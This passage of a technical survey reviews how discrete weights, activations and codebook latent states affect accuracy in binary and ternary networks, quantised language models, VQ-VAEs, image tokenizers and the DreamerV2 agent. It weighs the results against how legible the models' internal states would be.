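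The internal state that someone would inspect includes the activations but not the weights, so it matters how much of the lost accuracy comes from binary activations and how much from binary weights.

### Binary weights

*BinaryConnect* (Courbariaux, Bengio and David, 2015) replaces each weight with its sign and leaves the activations continuous. Gradient descent changes weights in tiny steps, which rounding would erase, so BinaryConnect keeps a continuous copy of every weight. The network computes with the signs, and training updates the copies. A copy might drift from 0.3 to −0.01 over thousands of steps, and the weight flips from +1 to −1 only when the copy crosses zero.

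Binary weights did not reduce accuracy on small images. The binary-weight network had an error rate of 9.90% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10.64% for the same network with continuous weights, and the two were level on MNIST. Courbariaux and colleagues think that rounding acts as noise that discourages overfitting. However, the continuous network had no protection against overfitting. Dropout, a standard way to reduce it, gave fewer errors than binary weights on MNIST.

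The full-size ImageNet, with 1.2 million training photographs, was much harder. When Rastegari and colleagues applied BinaryConnect to AlexNet, a well-known image classifier from 2012, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 35.4%. They recovered all of it with one extra number per filter (a filter is a set of weights that the network slides across the image). Instead of approximating the weights *w* by their signs alone, they multiplied the signs by a scaling factor α. The factor that minimises the squared error is the average size of the weights:

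$$\alpha = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i|.$$

For example, the weights 0.9, −0.1, 0.5 and −0.5 have an average size of 0.5. This average is their scaling factor, so they become 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. With these factors, the binary-weight AlexNet reached 56.8%, slightly above the original. Learning the factors by gradient descent instead of computing them as averages gave only 46.2%.

### Binary activations

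Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues also rounded the activations in *Binarized Neural Networks* (2016), using a straight-through estimator to train through the sign function. Their networks came close to the best results of the time on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of photographed house numbers. *Quantized Neural Networks* (2016), a longer account of the method, reported 41.8% accuracy on ImageNet for a binary AlexNet. Rastegari and colleagues got only 27.9% with their own version of the method, so the result depended heavily on the details of training.

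XNOR-Net, their alternative, reached 44.2%. Besides scaling factors, it needed a different order of operations within each block, with normalisation just before the rounding step. In the usual order it scored 30.3%. The same paper separates the cost of binary weights from that of binary activations on two networks:

| Network | Ordinary | Binary weights only | Binary weights and activations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
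| AlexNet | 56.6% | 56.8% | 44.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.3% | 60.8% | 51.2% |

In AlexNet, all of the lost accuracy came from making the activations binary. In ResNet-18, an 18-layer network from 2015, binary weights lowered accuracy by 8.5 points and binary activations lowered it by another 9.6. AlexNet has about five times as many weights as ResNet-18, which may be why binary weights did not lower its accuracy.

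Later work reduced the accuracy lost by using discrete weights. In a comparison in *ReActNet* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2020), the best ResNet-18 with three-valued weights and continuous activations reached 66.6% accuracy, 2.7 points below the ordinary network. Neither row of the table covers binary activations with continuous weights, the combination most relevant to legibility.

Activations with slightly more than two values recover much of the loss. *Quantized Neural Networks* increased AlexNet's activations from one bit to two (from two possible values to four) while keeping its weights binary. Accuracy rose from 41.8% to 51.0%, closing more than 60% of the gap. The experiment was prompted by the binary network making nearly as many errors on its training photographs as on new ones. A network with spare capacity normally does noticeably better on its training data. Either the binary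 units carried too little information, or training failed to make good use of them. The two-bit result suggests that the units carried too little information, but later experiments showed that training also mattered a great deal.

### Continuous shortcuts around binary units

A binary convolution produces integers rather than binary values. A 3 × 3 filter over 32 channels adds up 288 products, each +1 or −1, so the sum can take 289 different values, which is just over 8 bits of information. The next sign function reduces it to one bit.

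*Bi-Real Net* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2018) kept the sum by adding a shortcut that carries it, after normalisation, past the next binary layer and into that layer's output. This takes one addition per value. An 18-layer Bi-Real Net reached 56.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 69.3% for the ordinary ResNet-18. With 34 layers the figures were 62.2% and 73.3%, and with 152 layers they were 64.5% and 76.5%.

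Liu and colleagues also trained networks with the same weights and layers but fewer shortcuts, in binary and continuous versions:

| Shortcuts | Binary, 18 layers | Continuous, 18 layers | Binary, 34 layers | Continuous, 34 layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Around every layer | 56.4% | 68.5% | 62.2% | 70.4% |
| Around every two layers | 45.7% | 67.8% | 49.0% | 69.1% |
| None | 12.1% | 67.5% | 2.6% | 66.8% |

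Removing shortcuts hardly affects the continuous networks but makes the binary ones fail almost completely. For legibility, this is probably the most important result in the literature on binary networks. The successful networks are only partly discrete, because their binary units read from and add to a continuous running total, much like a transformer's residual stream. Someone who inspected only the bits would miss whatever passes along the shortcuts.

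Removing the shortcuts narrows the channel, but it also makes training harder, because shortcuts give gradients an easy route back through the network. The 55-point drop therefore can't be attributed solely to forcing all information through bits. In the same paper, the 18-layer binary network with every shortcut in place reached 32.9% with the usual training method. It reached 56.4% with a better starting point, a closer approximation to the slope of the sign function, and weight updates that took the size of each weight into account. This 23.5-point gain came from training alone, since the finished networks have the same structure and can hold the same information.

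### Learned thresholds

The sign function compares every activation with zero, which is often a poor threshold. If a channel's values are slightly too high, patches of background become +1 along with the object, and if they are too low, the object disappears. Liu and colleagues illustrate this in *ReActNet* with feature maps, which are pictures of one channel's activations across an image. A small shift in the activations leaves the object clear in the continuous maps but makes the binary maps look completely different. Rounding can therefore make an internal state harder to read by eye as well as less accurate.

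ReActNet learns a threshold for each channel and how to shift and bend the values that come out of each binary layer. Without these changes, the binary network scored 62.5% on ImageNet, including 1.4 points from distillation, in which it learns to copy the output probabilities of a continuous network. Learned thresholds alone raised accuracy to 66.1%, and learned shifting and bending alone raised it to 67.4%. Together they raised it to 69.4%, compared with 72.4% for the continuous version of the network.

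Learned thresholds recovered accuracy without making the network less discrete, because a unit that compares its input with 0.37 is just as discrete as one that compares it with 0. ReActNet also keeps the shortcuts, which recovered accuracy by giving up some discreteness.

### Reaching 80% on ImageNet

In 2022, BNext (Guo et al.) became the first binary network to exceed 80% accuracy on ImageNet. It scored 80.57%, 1.9 points below ConvNeXt-T, a continuous network used as one of its teachers in distillation.

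BNext achieves this small gap with about 52 billion binary operations per image, while ConvNeXt-T performs about 4.5 billion ordinary ones. That is about twelve times as many operations, though each binary one takes far less computation. BNext also has continuous shortcuts, and small side branches that rescale each binary layer's output based on the values entering and leaving that layer. When Guo and colleagues stored the non-binary parts in 4 and 8 bits instead of 32, the model shrank from 106 to 48 megabytes, so those parts had taken up more than half of its storage.

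ResNet-18 gives a better view of progress, because researchers have binarised versions of it since 2016:

| Method | Year | ImageNet accuracy | Main change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain binarisation | 2016 | 42.2% | |
| XNOR-Net | 2016 | 51.2% | Scaling factors |
| Bi-Real Net | 2018 | 56.4% | Continuous shortcuts around every layer |
| Bi-Real Net with ReActNet's functions | 2020 | 65.5% | Learned thresholds and shifts |
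| BNext-18 | 2022 | 68.4% | Side branches and new training methods |
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 2015 | 69.3% to 69.6% | |

Over six years, the gap fell from 27 points to about one. The last row of binary results looks slightly better than it should, because BNext-18 learned from a larger network's outputs, while the ordinary ResNet-18 learned only from labels. The ordinary network would probably also improve if it learned from a larger network.

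Progress since then has been slower. *SURGE* (2026), which adjusts the approximate gradients used in training, improved on an earlier method by 0.6 points for a binary ResNet-18 trained in one stage and by 0.2 points for one trained in two. *BD-Net* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) extended binarisation to a compact type of convolution that had been hard to binarise, partly by allowing a third value.

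*Beyond a Single Sign* (Gupta, Yayla and Kumar, 2026) gives each activation two thresholds instead of one. The layer outputs a separate bit for each threshold, so the next layer can respond differently to activations above only the lower threshold and those above both. This raised a binary vision transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 74.60% to 75.83%. A control that averaged the two bits into one three-valued number reached 75.33%, so keeping the bits separate accounts for 0.5 points of the gain. The other 0.73 points are harder to interpret because both two-threshold versions also pass a continuous copy of each activation to the next layer.

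### Ternary language models

Early attempts to binarise language models went badly. *Quantized Neural Networks* tests small recurrent models, which read text one word at a time, trained on newspaper articles. It measures their perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among. A 32-bit model had a perplexity of 97. Perplexity rose only to 100 with 4-bit weights and activations, but to 220 with 2-bit weights and 3-bit activations. A 4-bit model with three times as many units also reached 97. Binary weights performed so badly in preliminary tests that the paper gives no figures for them.

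Transformers tolerated binary weights better. In 2023 Wang, Ma and colleagues at Microsoft Research published *BitNet*, which trains a transformer from scratch with weights of +1 and −1, keeping continuous copies of the weights during training as BinaryConnect does. The activations entering each multiplication have 8 bits, or 256 levels. At 6.7 billion parameters, perplexity was about 17.1, compared with 15.2 for an ordinary transformer, which is a loss gap of 0.12.

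The same group's BitNet b1.58 (2024) allows weights of −1, 0 and +1. The name comes from log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58, the number of bits needed to record one of three equally likely options. To round a weight matrix, BitNet b1.58 divides it by the average absolute value of its entries and takes the nearest of the three values. For example, the weights 0.9, −0.1, 0.5 and −0.5 become 1, 0, 1 and −1. Binary rounding would have turned the −0.1 into −1, whereas a weight of 0 removes an unimportant input's effect on a unit.

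The researchers trained ternary and ordinary models on 100 billion tokens each:

| Parameters | Ordinary perplexity | Ternary perplexity | Loss gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 700 million | 12.33 | 12.87 | 0.043 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.25 | 11.29 | 0.004 |
| 3 billion | 10.04 | 9.91 | −0.013 |

The ternary model was slightly better at the largest size. Removing information from the weights seems unlikely to have helped, and a difference this small could easily come from the training settings, which differ between the two kinds of model.

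BitNet b1.58 2B4T (2025), a ternary model with about two billion parameters, was trained on four trillion tokens. It averaged 54.2% on a set of standard tests, compared with 55.2% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the best of several ordinary models with one to two billion parameters. It used a fraction of the memory those models needed. The comparison shows that a ternary model can be competitive at this size, but it does not measure how much ternary weights reduce performance, because the models were trained on different data.

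### Weights stored as codes

Other researchers compress trained models by storing their weights as entries from a codebook. In its main setting, *CoS-VQ* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides the weights into groups of six and replaces each group with one of 4,096 codes. Identifying the code takes 12 bits, or 2 bits per weight, plus a little for a scale that many groups share. *Multi-Bitwidth Quantization for LLMs Using Additive Codebooks* (Babaoglu, Chen and Khisti, 2026) instead represents each group as a sum of codes from several codebooks, so that a device short of memory can leave some of them out.

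Prutianova, Bogdanova and colleagues (2026), in *Trainable Vector Quantization for Large Language Models*, choose the discrete codes using a continuous copy of the weights and a straight-through estimator. Their best 2-bit version of Llama3-8B averaged 65.0% on five question-answering tests, down from 68.7% at 16 bits. For Llama3-70B the average fell from 75.4% to 72.8%. At 2 bits per weight, the 70-billion-parameter model needs about 17.5 gigabytes, slightly more than the 16 gigabytes of the 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, and it scores four points higher. So for a fixed amount of memory, a larger model with less precise weights can be better than a smaller model with more precise ones.

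However, the measured damage depends on the test. On general web text, the loss rose by 0.17 for the smaller model and 0.13 for the larger one. On Wikipedia articles, it rose by 0.25 for the smaller model and 0.55 for the larger one. The 16-bit Llama3-70B is unusually good at predicting those articles, perhaps because it has memorised parts of them. Compression may destroy memorised text before it affects general skills.

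Codebook weights provide evidence only about performance loss, because they are the same for every input and the activations stay continuous. The codebook models of Tamkin and colleagues instead select new codes at every token.

### How many more parameters a low-bit model needs

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, fitted a formula to more than 465 training runs. It treats low precision as a loss of parameters. A model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens has the loss

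$$L = A\,N_{\text{eff}}^{-\alpha} + B\,D^{-\beta} + E,$$

where α is now an exponent, and the effective number of parameters is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N\,\big(1-e^{-P_w/\gamma_w}\big)\big(1-e^{-P_a/\gamma_a}\big)\big(1-e^{-P_{kv}/\gamma_{kv}}\big).$$

Each *P* is the number of bits used for the weights, the activations, or the keys and values that attention stores for earlier tokens. Each γ is a fitted constant that sets how quickly extra bits stop helping. Because the factors multiply, the harm from each kind of rounding is independent of the other two in this law.

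If only the weights change, a low-bit model matches a 16-bit one when both have the same effective size. It then needs more parameters by a factor of

$$\frac{1-e^{-16/\gamma_w}}{1-e^{-P_w/\gamma_w}}.$$

The table gives this factor for γ values of 2 and 3 bits, which is roughly the range of the paper's fits for weights and activations:

| Bits per weight | Factor if γ = 2 | Factor if γ = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
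| 8 | 1.02 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 1.16 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 1.58 (ternary) | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 1 (binary) | 2.5 | 3.5 |

By this estimate, a ternary model needs about twice as many parameters as an ordinary one. The lower rows are extrapolations, because the law is based mainly on runs with more than two bits.

Other measurements allow a rough check. Interpolation between the BitNet b1.58 results implies that a ternary model needs 1.2 times as many parameters to match the ordinary 700-million-parameter model, 1.02 times as many to match the 1.3-billion one, and no extra at 3 billion. Xu and colleagues tested an earlier codebook method, PV-Tuning, on Qwen3 models at about 2 bits per weight. The compressed 8-billion-parameter model scored 66.8% on six tests, the same as the 4-billion model at 16 bits. The compressed 14-billion model scored 70.9%, just above the 70.4% of the 8-billion model at 16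 bits. These scores suggest that a compressed model needs a little under twice as many parameters to match a 16-bit one, although interpolating the perplexities gives only 1.2 to 1.4 times as many.

The estimated factors range from about 1 to 2.4. The estimates also differ in how the penalty changes with model size, which matters more for competitiveness. In Kumar and colleagues' law, the factor is the same at every size, while in the BitNet results the penalty disappears as models grow. The BitNet trend is based on three pairs of models and a short training run, so it is weak evidence that a ternary model with several hundred billion parameters would have no penalty.

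Using fewer bits doesn't currently reduce training compute much, because training still requires continuous copies of the weights. A low-bit model with twice the parameters of a full-precision one therefore takes about twice the compute to train on the same text, unless the chips can exploit low-precision arithmetic during training.

Better training can make ternary models considerably more accurate. In *ParetoQ*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) start from an ordinary trained model and spend about the last tenth of the training budget fine-tuning it at low precision. Their ternary model with 600 million parameters was more accurate than an earlier ternary model with 3 billion. They also found that at three bits or more, the fine-tuned model stays close to the original, but at two bits or fewer, its internal representations change substantially. That would make it harder to learn about an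 ordinary model by studying its ternary version.

### Fewer bits for activations

Except for the small recurrent models, all the low-bit language models described so far use at least 8 bits for activations. The main obstacle to going lower is outliers, a few channels with far larger values than the rest. Suppose a layer's activations are all between −5 and 5, except for one that is 100. A 4-bit scale with seven equal steps on each side of zero needs steps of about 14 to reach 100, so all the other values round to zero.

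BitNet a4.8 (2024) reduces the inputs to the attention and feedforward blocks to 4 bits. It keeps 8 bits for the values inside the blocks, where outliers are more of a problem, and sets many of those values to zero. BitNet v2 (2025) reduces almost all of these values to 4 bits by first applying a Hadamard transform, which replaces the channels with sums and differences of all of them, spreading each outlier over the whole vector. Both papers report little loss of performance. But the Hadamard transform can make the values less legible, because if a channel stood for one thing, the transform spreads its value across all the channels.

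The same difficulty appears in *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025), by Chen and colleagues, which trained models with 4-bit weights and activations. The largest source of error was the activations entering the last step of each feedforward block, which contained outliers. In the largest such experiment, reported in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model on ten trillion tokens, mostly in 4-bit arithmetic. It scored 62.6% on a demanding knowledge test, the same as an 8-bit version. However, each group of 16 numbers in that format shares a scaling factor, and some layers keep higher precision, so an activation can take far more than 16 different values.

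*BiT* (2022), also led by Zechun Liu, made a fully binary language model by binarising the weights and activations of BERT, a transformer for tasks such as classifying sentences. Its best version scored within 5.9% of the ordinary BERT on a standard set of tests. Generating text is more demanding than choosing a label, and the BitNet models, which generate text, use activations of at least 4 bits.

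By Kumar and colleagues' law, a network with 4-bit weights and activations would need 1.3 to 1.8 times as many parameters. With 1-bit weights and activations, it would need 6 to 12 times as many, but this estimate is little more than a guess because it is so far outside the fitted range.

### What a one-bit unit means

Binary networks can compute well even though their units are only on or off, at least when continuous values can bypass those units. Estimates of the accuracy lost to discreteness can quickly become outdated. In 2016, binarizing the weights and activations of a ResNet-18 lowered its ImageNet accuracy by nearly 20 percentage points, but most of that loss turned out to be avoidable.

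Discrete units are not necessarily easy to understand. A weight of +1 shows that one unit pushes another upwards, but not what either unit represents. A binary unit has no degrees of firing to interpret, but it can still be polysemantic. Ten on-or-off units have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states, so they can record which one of 1,000 features is present. Each unit could then be on for about 500 unrelated features, and no single unit would have a meaning that anyone could name.

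Efficiency encourages codes whose units are on half the time, because each unit then carries a full bit, the most a binary unit can. Liu and colleagues found that learned thresholds made +1 and −1 more evenly balanced in ReActNet, and took this as a sign that the network was using its bits better. A unit that stands for something specific, such as text in French, is usually off. If it is on for 1% of inputs, it carries only about 0.08 bits, so it would take at least 12 such units to match one balanced unit.

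A legible design probably loses performance from this as well as from rounding. The layers of a binary network can also carry much more information than the codebook layers that Tamkin and colleagues tested. A layer of 1,024 binary activations can carry 1,024 bits, while eight codes out of 10,000 can carry 91. The one-point gap of BNext-18 and the roughly twofold increase in parameters needed with ternary weights are therefore best read as the effects of discreteness under favourable conditions, where codes are dense and continuous paths remain open.

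## Vector-quantised models and discrete latent states, 2017 to 2026

Vector quantisation replaces a whole vector with the nearest entry in a codebook, whereas binary networks round each number separately. The layer's output is then one of a list of entries, each of which a person could in principle name. Since 2017 researchers have built such layers into image generators, speech models and game-playing agents, mostly to compress data or to let language-model methods produce pictures. These systems allow some of the most direct comparisons between discrete and continuous states. Discrete codes have usually made generated images worse, but they have made some agents better at their tasks.

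### How a VQ-VAE works

An autoencoder has an encoder network, which compresses an input into a small internal state (the latent state), and a decoder network, which reconstructs the input from that state. In a variational autoencoder, or VAE, the latent state is a set of continuous numbers with some noise added. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) introduced the VQ-VAE, in which the latent state is made up of discrete codes instead.

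The encoder turns an image into a grid of vectors. For each vector, the model finds the nearest of *K* codes and passes that code to the decoder. If the encoder outputs (0.9, 0.2) and the nearest code is (1, 0), the decoder receives (1, 0), and the difference between the two is lost.

Choosing the nearest code is a step function, so training uses a straight-through estimator, which has the bias described earlier. The estimator computes the gradient of the error at the chosen code, (1, 0), and applies it unchanged to the encoder's output, (0.9, 0.2). Over many updates, that output may move until another code is nearer, and the decoder's input then jumps to that code.

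Since the copied gradient bypasses the codebook, the reconstruction error doesn't train the codes. The full loss therefore has two more terms:

$$L = -\log p(x \mid e_k) + \lVert \mathrm{sg}[z] - e_k \rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert z - \mathrm{sg}[e_k] \rVert^2.$$

Here *x* is the input, *z* is the encoder's output, *e*ₖ is the nearest code, and sg ("stop gradient") marks a quantity that training treats as a constant. The first term is the reconstruction error, which trains the encoder and decoder. The second, the codebook loss, moves the chosen code towards the encoder's output, which in the example means from (1, 0) towards (0.9, 0.2). The third, the commitment loss, pulls the encoder's output towards the code. Without it, the outputs could keep growing while the codes lagged behind. Van den Oord and colleagues set β to 0.25 and found that values from 0.1 to 2 gave much the same results.

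To generate new images, a second network learned to predict the codes one after another, much as a language model predicts tokens. The decoder then turned the predicted codes into pixels.

"Neural Discrete Representation Learning", the 2017 paper that introduced the VQ-VAE, compared discrete and continuous latent states on CIFAR-10. It reported results in bits per dimension, the average number of bits that a compression scheme based on the model would need for each of an image's 3,072 colour values. With the same basic architecture, a continuous VAE needed 4.51 bits, the VQ-VAE 4.67, and a model trained with VIMCO, an earlier method for discrete latent states, 5.14. The VQ-VAE therefore needed 3.5% more bits than the continuous VAE, or about 490 more per image. It also closed about three-quarters of the gap between VIMCO and the continuous VAE, so much of the earlier performance loss with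 discrete states was probably due to the training method.

An ImageNet photograph of 128 by 128 pixels takes up 393,216 bits as raw pixels, but only 9,216 bits as a 32 by 32 grid of codes from a codebook of 512. Van den Oord and colleagues describe the images reconstructed from these codes as only slightly blurrier than the originals.

### Codebook collapse

Many models use only a small fraction of their codes, a failure called codebook collapse. The codebook loss updates only the codes that are nearest to an encoder output. The other codes stay fixed while the encoder keeps changing, and they may never be chosen again. *NSVQ* (2026) and *Beyond Stationarity* (2026) attribute collapse to this mismatch between a drifting encoder and a codebook that changes only a few entries at a time.

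One of the oldest remedies drops the codebook loss and sets each code to a moving average of the encoder outputs assigned to it. Van den Oord and colleagues describe it in an appendix. For each code, the model keeps a running count *N* of assigned outputs and a running sum *m* of those outputs, and after each batch it updates both:

$$N \leftarrow 0.99\,N + 0.01\,n, \qquad m \leftarrow 0.99\,m + 0.01\sum_j z_j, \qquad e = \frac{m}{N},$$

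where *n* is the number of outputs assigned to the code in that batch. This helps active codes keep up with the encoder, but it can't revive a dead one. If *n* is zero, *N* and *m* shrink by the same factor, so their ratio *e* doesn't move. Models trained this way still collapse in some settings. In one comparison, a VQ-VAE with moving averages used all 8,192 codes when it chose the code at the shortest distance, but only 31% of them when it chose the code at the smallest angle.

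Resets find codes that the model has stopped using during training and move them somewhere useful. One kind, called splitting, moves them next to heavily used codes. Mentzer, Minnen and colleagues (2023), in *Finite Scalar Quantization*, measured the effect of splitting on a model that estimates depth from photographs. With splitting, the model used 99% of its 4,096 codes. Without it, the model used only 32 codes (0.78%), which reduced the capacity of each choice from 12 bits to 5. The predictions had jagged edges, but the average error rose by only about 5%, from 0.468 to 0.490, so most of the codebook's capacity did little for the task.

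*Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* (2026) tests whether models with several levels of codes reconstruct images better than models with one level. Periodic resets improved both kinds, and the difference almost disappeared when resets were combined with other remedies for codebook collapse. When one discrete design appears to outperform another, the gap may therefore only reflect how badly each codebook had collapsed.

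#### Codebooks that nobody has to learn

Finite scalar quantisation, described by Mentzer and colleagues, replaces the learned codebook with a fixed grid of codes. The encoder outputs a few numbers, a bounding function keeps each within a fixed range, and the model rounds each to the nearest of a few levels. Four numbers with 8, 5, 5 and 5 levels give 1,000 possible combinations, about as many as the entries in a 1,024-code codebook. Because the grid is fixed, codes cannot drift away from the encoder's outputs, and the method needs neither a codebook loss nor a commitment loss.

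On small ImageNet images, ordinary vector quantisation never used more than about 1,000 codes once the codebook had more than 2,048 entries, even with an extra penalty for uneven use. Its reconstructions were best at 2,048 entries and got worse with larger codebooks. The fixed grid used nearly all of 16,384 codes, and its reconstructions kept improving as codes were added, but generated images stopped improving at about 4,096 codes. Mentzer and colleagues found that larger sets of codes were harder for the second network to predict.

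Lookup-free quantisation, from *Language Model Beats Diffusion* (2023), goes further and keeps only the sign of each number. Eighteen numbers give 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible codes, so the codebook is in effect a layer of 18 binary units like those in binary networks. A training penalty encourages clear-cut individual choices and even use of the codes overall. Reconstruction and generation both kept improving as the vocabulary grew, whereas with ordinary codebooks very large vocabularies made generated images worse. The second network can predict each code as two halves with 512 options each, instead of choosing among 262,144 options at once.

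#### The rotation trick

Straight-through training gives the same gradient to every encoder output assigned to a code, whether the output is next to the code or at the edge of its territory. Fifty, Junkins and colleagues (2024), in *Restructuring Vector Quantization with the Rotation Trick*, use the output's position. They write the step from the encoder's output *z* to its code *e* as a rotation *R* and a change of length:

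$$e = \frac{\lVert e \rVert}{\lVert z \rVert}\,R\,z.$$

The decoder's input is the same as before. On the backward pass, training treats the rotation and scaling as constants, so it rotates the gradient by the angle between *e* and *z* instead of copying it. If the loss pushes the code away from the origin, each encoder output assigned to it moves away from the origin in its own direction. The outputs spread apart, and those at the edge may cross into the region assigned to an unused code. If the loss pushes the code towards the origin, the outputs move closer together, which reduces the rounding error.

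Researchers usually measure image quality by FID (Fréchet Inception Distance), which compares the statistics of two sets of images as seen by a standard image classifier. Lower is better. Reconstruction FID compares decoded images with the originals, and generation FID compares newly made images with real ones. The table shows what the fixes did in several settings:

| Fix | Codebook size | Codes used | Effect |
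| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Splitting busy codes | 4,096 | 0.78% → 99% | Depth error 0.490 → 0.468 |
| Finite scalar quantisation | about 1,000 | 81% → 100% | Generation FID 4.51 → 4.53 |
| Rotation trick | 16,384 | 2% → 27% | Reconstruction FID 5.0 → 1.1 |
| Rotation trick | 8,192 | 15% → 86% | Reconstruction FID 0.53 → 0.27 |
| Rotation trick | 1,024 | 95% → 98% | Reconstruction FID 7.3 → 4.6 |

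The usage figures are not fully comparable. Fifty and colleagues count the codes used in a single batch, while Mentzer and colleagues count those used at least once across a whole validation set, which gives higher numbers.

Codebook usage is also a poor guide to image quality. In the second row it reached 100% and the images got no better. In the last row it barely changed, yet reconstruction improved by more than a third and the distance between encoder outputs and codes fell to about a seventieth of its former value. Fifty and colleagues also tried giving the encoder the exact gradient at its own output, as if there were no rounding. In one setting this worsened reconstruction FID from 19.0 to 25.4, while the rotation trick improved it to 16.5. They suspect that the exact gradient trains the encoder for an ordinary autoencoder, while the decoder has to work with codes.

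Collapse still occurs, but there are now many ways to prevent it. *Dense Coverage, Sparse Refinement* (2026), which compresses the messages that vehicles send one another about their surroundings, reports that only a few of the 1,024 codes in a standard codebook stayed in use. SimVQ, which moves all the codes together through a shared learned transformation, kept the whole codebook in use and gave a better trade-off between message size and accuracy than finite scalar quantisation. The methods proposed in *Beyond Stationarity* kept nearly all the codes in use at every codebook size tested. Collapse is therefore a failure of training, like the discretisation gap in logic gate networks, and better training has removed most of it.

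### Discrete and continuous tokens in image generation

Many image generators work in two stages. A tokenizer, usually an autoencoder, turns each picture into a few hundred tokens, and a transformer learns to predict them. If the tokens are discrete, the transformer can give each possible token a probability, as a language model does with words. A continuous token has infinitely many possible values, so the transformer needs another way to represent a probability distribution, and for years most researchers used discrete tokens instead.

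Li, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Autoregressive Image Generation without Vector Quantization*, found a practical way to generate images from continuous tokens instead of quantised ones. Their transformer outputs a vector that describes what the next token should be like. A small network then uses that vector to turn random noise into a continuous token over 100 denoising steps. This network learns by predicting the noise added to real tokens. The default version adds about 5% to the model's parameters and takes up about 10% of its running time.

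They compared the two kinds of token in transformers of about 400 million parameters, all trained for the same number of passes over ImageNet. The tokenizers came from the same public code library. Guidance, in the last two columns, is a sampling technique that exaggerates the effect of the requested label and usually improves FID.

| How the transformer predicts | Discrete FID | Continuous FID | Discrete, with guidance | Continuous, with guidance |
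| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Row by row, from earlier tokens | 19.58 | 19.23 | 4.92 | 4.69 |
| Random order, from earlier tokens | 16.22 | 13.07 | 4.36 | 4.07 |
| Random order, with attention in both directions | 8.75 | 3.43 | 3.50 | 1.84 |
| The same, several tokens at a time | 8.79 | 3.50 | 3.69 | 1.98 |

Continuous tokens did better in every comparison. The difference was negligible with the weakest generator, but with the best ones the discrete version's FID was more than twice as high. Presumably a poor generator makes so many mistakes of its own that the tokenizer's hardly matter. If so, experiments on weak models will tend to understate how much discrete states reduce performance.

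Li and colleagues also tested the new method with the discrete tokenizer, having the transformer predict the tokenizer's vectors before they were rounded. FID fell from 8.79 to 7.82. Switching to the continuous tokenizer then lowered it to 3.50. So less than a fifth of the gap came from how the transformer represented its predictions, and the rest came from the tokenizers. The discrete tokenizer had a reconstruction FID of 5.87 and the continuous one 1.43, a difference of 4.4, close to the remaining difference of 4.3 in the generated images.

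That makes the results depend heavily on the quality of the discrete tokenizer, and this experiment did not use the best one available. Li and colleagues also list published results for other systems, including MAGVIT-v2, the model with lookup-free codes. With 307 million parameters, it reached an FID of 3.65 without guidance and 1.78 with it. Li and colleagues' own continuous models reached 3.48 and 2.31 with 208 million parameters, and 2.60 and 1.78 with 479 million. The systems differ in too many ways for a controlled comparison, but with guidance, a model with a good discrete tokenizer matched the larger continuous model. Much of the twofold gap in the table therefore seems to come from the tokenizer used in this experiment rather than from discrete tokens in general.

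#### Whether the gap grows with scale

Fan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Fluid*, trained text-to-image generators with 150 million to 3 billion parameters, using discrete or continuous tokens and a fixed or random order. In all four versions, validation loss fell with size, following a power law, but image quality did not always improve. The discrete models' FID improved more slowly than the continuous models', and the discrete version with a fixed order stopped improving at about a billion parameters. The continuous version with a random order kept improving, with FID falling from 7.23 at 369 million parameters to 6.41 at 3.1 billion and 6.16 at 10.5 billion.

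Even at 3 billion parameters, the discrete models could not draw an accurate *Mona Lisa*, and they drew a corgi with mismatched eyes. Their tokenizer stored each 256-by-256 picture as 256 codes from a vocabulary of 8,192. At 13 bits per code, each picture took up 416 bytes, compared with nearly 200,000 for its raw pixels. A larger transformer can predict the codes better, but it can't restore detail missing from them.

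The apparently higher floor is specific to one frozen tokenizer, which could be given more capacity or trained better. The two tokenizers also differed in design and training data, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of discreteness. Discrete tokens do not explain all of the failures either. Scores for following the description, such as placing the right number of objects in the right positions, depended mainly on the order of prediction, and random order did better.

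More recent designs often combine discrete and continuous tokens, and *Compression Tells Intelligence* (2026), an overview of visual tokens, reports that such hybrids are becoming more common. *Rethinking Discrete Tokens* (2025) describes a system that first predicts discrete tokens and then uses them to guide the generation of continuous ones. Adding the discrete tokens lowered the FID of a continuous generator by up to 0.2 but made generation slightly slower. The proposed explanation is that the discrete tokens settle the overall structure, which makes the remaining details easier to predict. Someone who read only the discrete tokens in a hybrid would therefore see the outline of the picture but not its detail.

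### Game-playing agents with discrete states

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Some agents also learn a world model, a network that predicts the result of each action, so that they can practise on its predictions. The model's internal state must hold the information needed to predict the future, but not every pixel.

*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) introduced DreamerV2, an agent that learned to play 55 Atari video games. At each step, its world model describes the situation with 32 discrete variables, each of which takes one of 32 values, for a total of 160 bits. DreamerV2's predecessor used continuous variables with a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. When Hafner and colleagues replaced DreamerV2's discrete variables with Gaussian ones and changed nothing else, the agent did worse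 on 42 games and better on 8, with 5 ties (scores within 5% of each other). Its average score fell from 0.25 to 0.19, on a scale where 1 means matching the human world record on every game.

Few comparisons across this many tasks have favoured discrete states so clearly. But alongside its 32 discrete variables, DreamerV2's world model keeps a continuous vector that it updates at every step and uses in all its predictions. The experiment therefore shows that making part of the state discrete can maintain or even improve performance when the model also keeps a continuous memory.

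Hafner and colleagues wrote that they did not know why the discrete variables helped, and suggested four explanations, which they left for others to test:

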